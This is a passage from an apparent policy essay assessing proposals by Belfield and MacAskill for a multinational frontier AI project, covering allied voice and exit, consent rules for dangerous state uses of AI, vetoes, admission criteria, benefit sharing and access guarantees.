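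Belfield still ranks this partnership above both a private and a purely national project on five of seven criteria, including resistance to misuse. It comes second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are Belfield's own judgements, and they depend on two ways the allies could have influence without votes, by raising concerns inside the project ("voice") or by withdrawing from it ("exit").

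Allies with a voice in a joint project would probably know more about it. Members would have to tell one another when a training run will start, how long it will last and how much computing power it will use. Belfield contrasts this with the Manhattan Project, which American officials hid from most of their own government. Several governments discussing risk assessments might well catch mistakes that one leader and a few subordinates would miss. But the British testing dispute of September 2026 showed that Washington may not keep allies informed unless it has to.

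An ally's power to leave is useful only before it has paid, when its departure would cost the project money. Once the cluster stands on American soil, the United States can carry on without the ally. Belfield suggests starting with a pilot and deciding every year or two whether to pay for a larger cluster, so that trust can build gradually. Each decision would also renew the allies' bargaining power, which may be the best protection in the plan.

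Belfield's model is the F-35 fighter jet, which the United States developed with several allies. Partners share the cost, and their access depends partly on how much they contribute. The host state can also force a partner out. In 2019, the United States expelled Turkey, which made parts for the aircraft, because it had bought a Russian air defence system. Turkey's purchase raised a genuine security concern, but a host state could use the same power against an ally that merely raised an objection.

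Belfield considers how the partnership could reassure the adversaries it excludes. A rival might fear that one leader will secretly decide to launch a surprise attack using advanced AI. Belfield argues that a joint project would reduce this fear because it is hard to persuade several allies and companies in secret to support one. The project could also share some of its evidence with the rival, such as edited safety tests or proof that no hidden training run is under way.

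The evidence could help, especially if a rival can check it. The argument about surprise attack is weaker, because in the version Belfield considers most likely, the United States could attack without its allies' consent or even their knowledge. Beijing would be relying on a leak, and allied agencies kept the Crypto AG operation secret for decades. A rule that allies must approve any attack would strengthen the reassurance, but Belfield expects Washington to refuse one.

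### Rules that would answer the objection

A better treaty would start by requiring members' consent before any of them uses the AI against outsiders. It could list the most dangerous uses, such as interfering in elections, disabling power grids and spying on whole populations, and require six of nine founders to approve each one in advance. Inspectors from several countries would need access to the logs, and a member accused of breaking the rule would lose its vote in that case. An exception for emergencies might let a government act first and report within 72 hours, though misuse could do all its damage in that time.

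This would be a bigger sacrifice for the United States than any other change. American agencies would have to describe secret operations to foreign officials, any of whom might leak them or say no. The United States does not generally ask allies for permission to spy or launch cyberattacks, so it would be giving up a freedom it has now. It could also get around the rule by using a model from outside the project, unless the ban on separate frontier training worked.

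Admitting a less similar country would make the consent rule more useful, but only if that country's consent were required. Suppose Brazil joined as a tenth founder and seven of the ten had to agree. If the original nine shared a motive for some misuse, they could outvote Brazil, and the risk in the example above would stay at about 10%. If the rule instead required agreement from Brazil and six of the original nine, and Brazil decided independently with the same 20% chance of saying yes, the risk would fall to about 2%.

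Brazil's veto would also block some helpful uses. If each country had an 80% chance of backing a helpful use, the veto would lower the chance of approval from about 86% to 69%. Washington would object to giving a BRICS member a veto over American operations, and it would worry about secrets reaching China or Russia. Limiting the veto to the short list of dangerous uses would reduce these problems but not remove them.

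Published admission criteria would help countries that want to join. Any member of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, could invest in the satellite system under the Intelsat (1971) agreement. MacAskill's plan would also help applicants, since turning one away takes a two-thirds vote. One hostile member could not keep a country out the way China has kept India out of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. But under the draft treaty, the United States might be able to keep a country out alone, so the founders' rule matters here as well.

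If admission were open, the United States could no longer offer or withhold membership as a valuable reward. It might also have to accept a country whose security it distrusts. But membership does not have to include the model weights. In MacAskill's plan, new members would get profits, influence and the right to buy advanced chips, while only the founders would hold parts of the key.

Many countries will never join, so guaranteed benefits matter more to them than admission rules. MacAskill would give non-members in good standing cheap but restricted access to the models, trade in AI products and 10% of the profits. If the project made $1 trillion a year in profit, each country would get about $260 million plus $6 per person, or about $320 million for a country of 10 million people.

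The bloc could still take all this away by deciding that a country was no longer in good standing. An independent tribunal would make the promise more believable, and the members could pay the money into a fund that no single government controls. The founders of Intelsat agreed in 1964 to set up an impartial tribunal for their own legal disputes. A tribunal that outsiders could use would cost the United States money and take away one of its ways to pressure them. The tribunal might also rule publicly against US agencies.

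Members need a right to keep their access after they object. The treaty could guarantee two years' notice before anyone cut a member off, at least from the models that protect hospitals and power grids. In the earlier calculation, an ally objecting alone had to care four times as much about the misuse as about its own access. If a guarantee reduced the chance of a cut-off from 20% to 5%, the ally would only need to care about the two equally.

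The United States might refuse to guarantee allies access because threatening to cut them off is its quickest way to influence them. It would also reasonably worry about having to keep serving a government that had leaked secrets or let in Chinese spies. An independent panel could suspend access for proven security failures, but if it took months, it would be too slow to stop a theft, so the United States would probably demand an emergency power to suspend access. That power would need a short time limit, or the United States could use it to make the same threat the guarantee was meant to remove.

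The allies could offer something in return, but money alone is unlikely to be enough. If the project cost $100 billion, the other eight founders would pay about $15 billion, less than one large American cloud company spends in a year. MacAskill lists cost-sharing first among the United States' reasons to join, and gives it more weight if American leaders expect AI to matter only about as much as electricity or the internet. The allies could also offer their researchers and a secure supply of chipmaking equipment, and MacAskill suggests that they form a coalition before approaching Washington. European governments did this in 1964, when they negotiated over Intelsat as a group.

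Other international organisations suggest which rules the United States might accept. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough survey, notes that major changes at the International Monetary Fund need 85% of the votes, and that only the United States has enough to block them alone. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, gives different groups of countries separate blocking power, and the United States has never joined. It did join ITER, an international fusion experiment that requires unanimity on many questions, but fusion research has less immediate military value than frontier AI. NATO also decides unanimously, but its members can still act outside the alliance, so a rule requiring members' consent on AI would check the United States only if it covered what the country does on its own.
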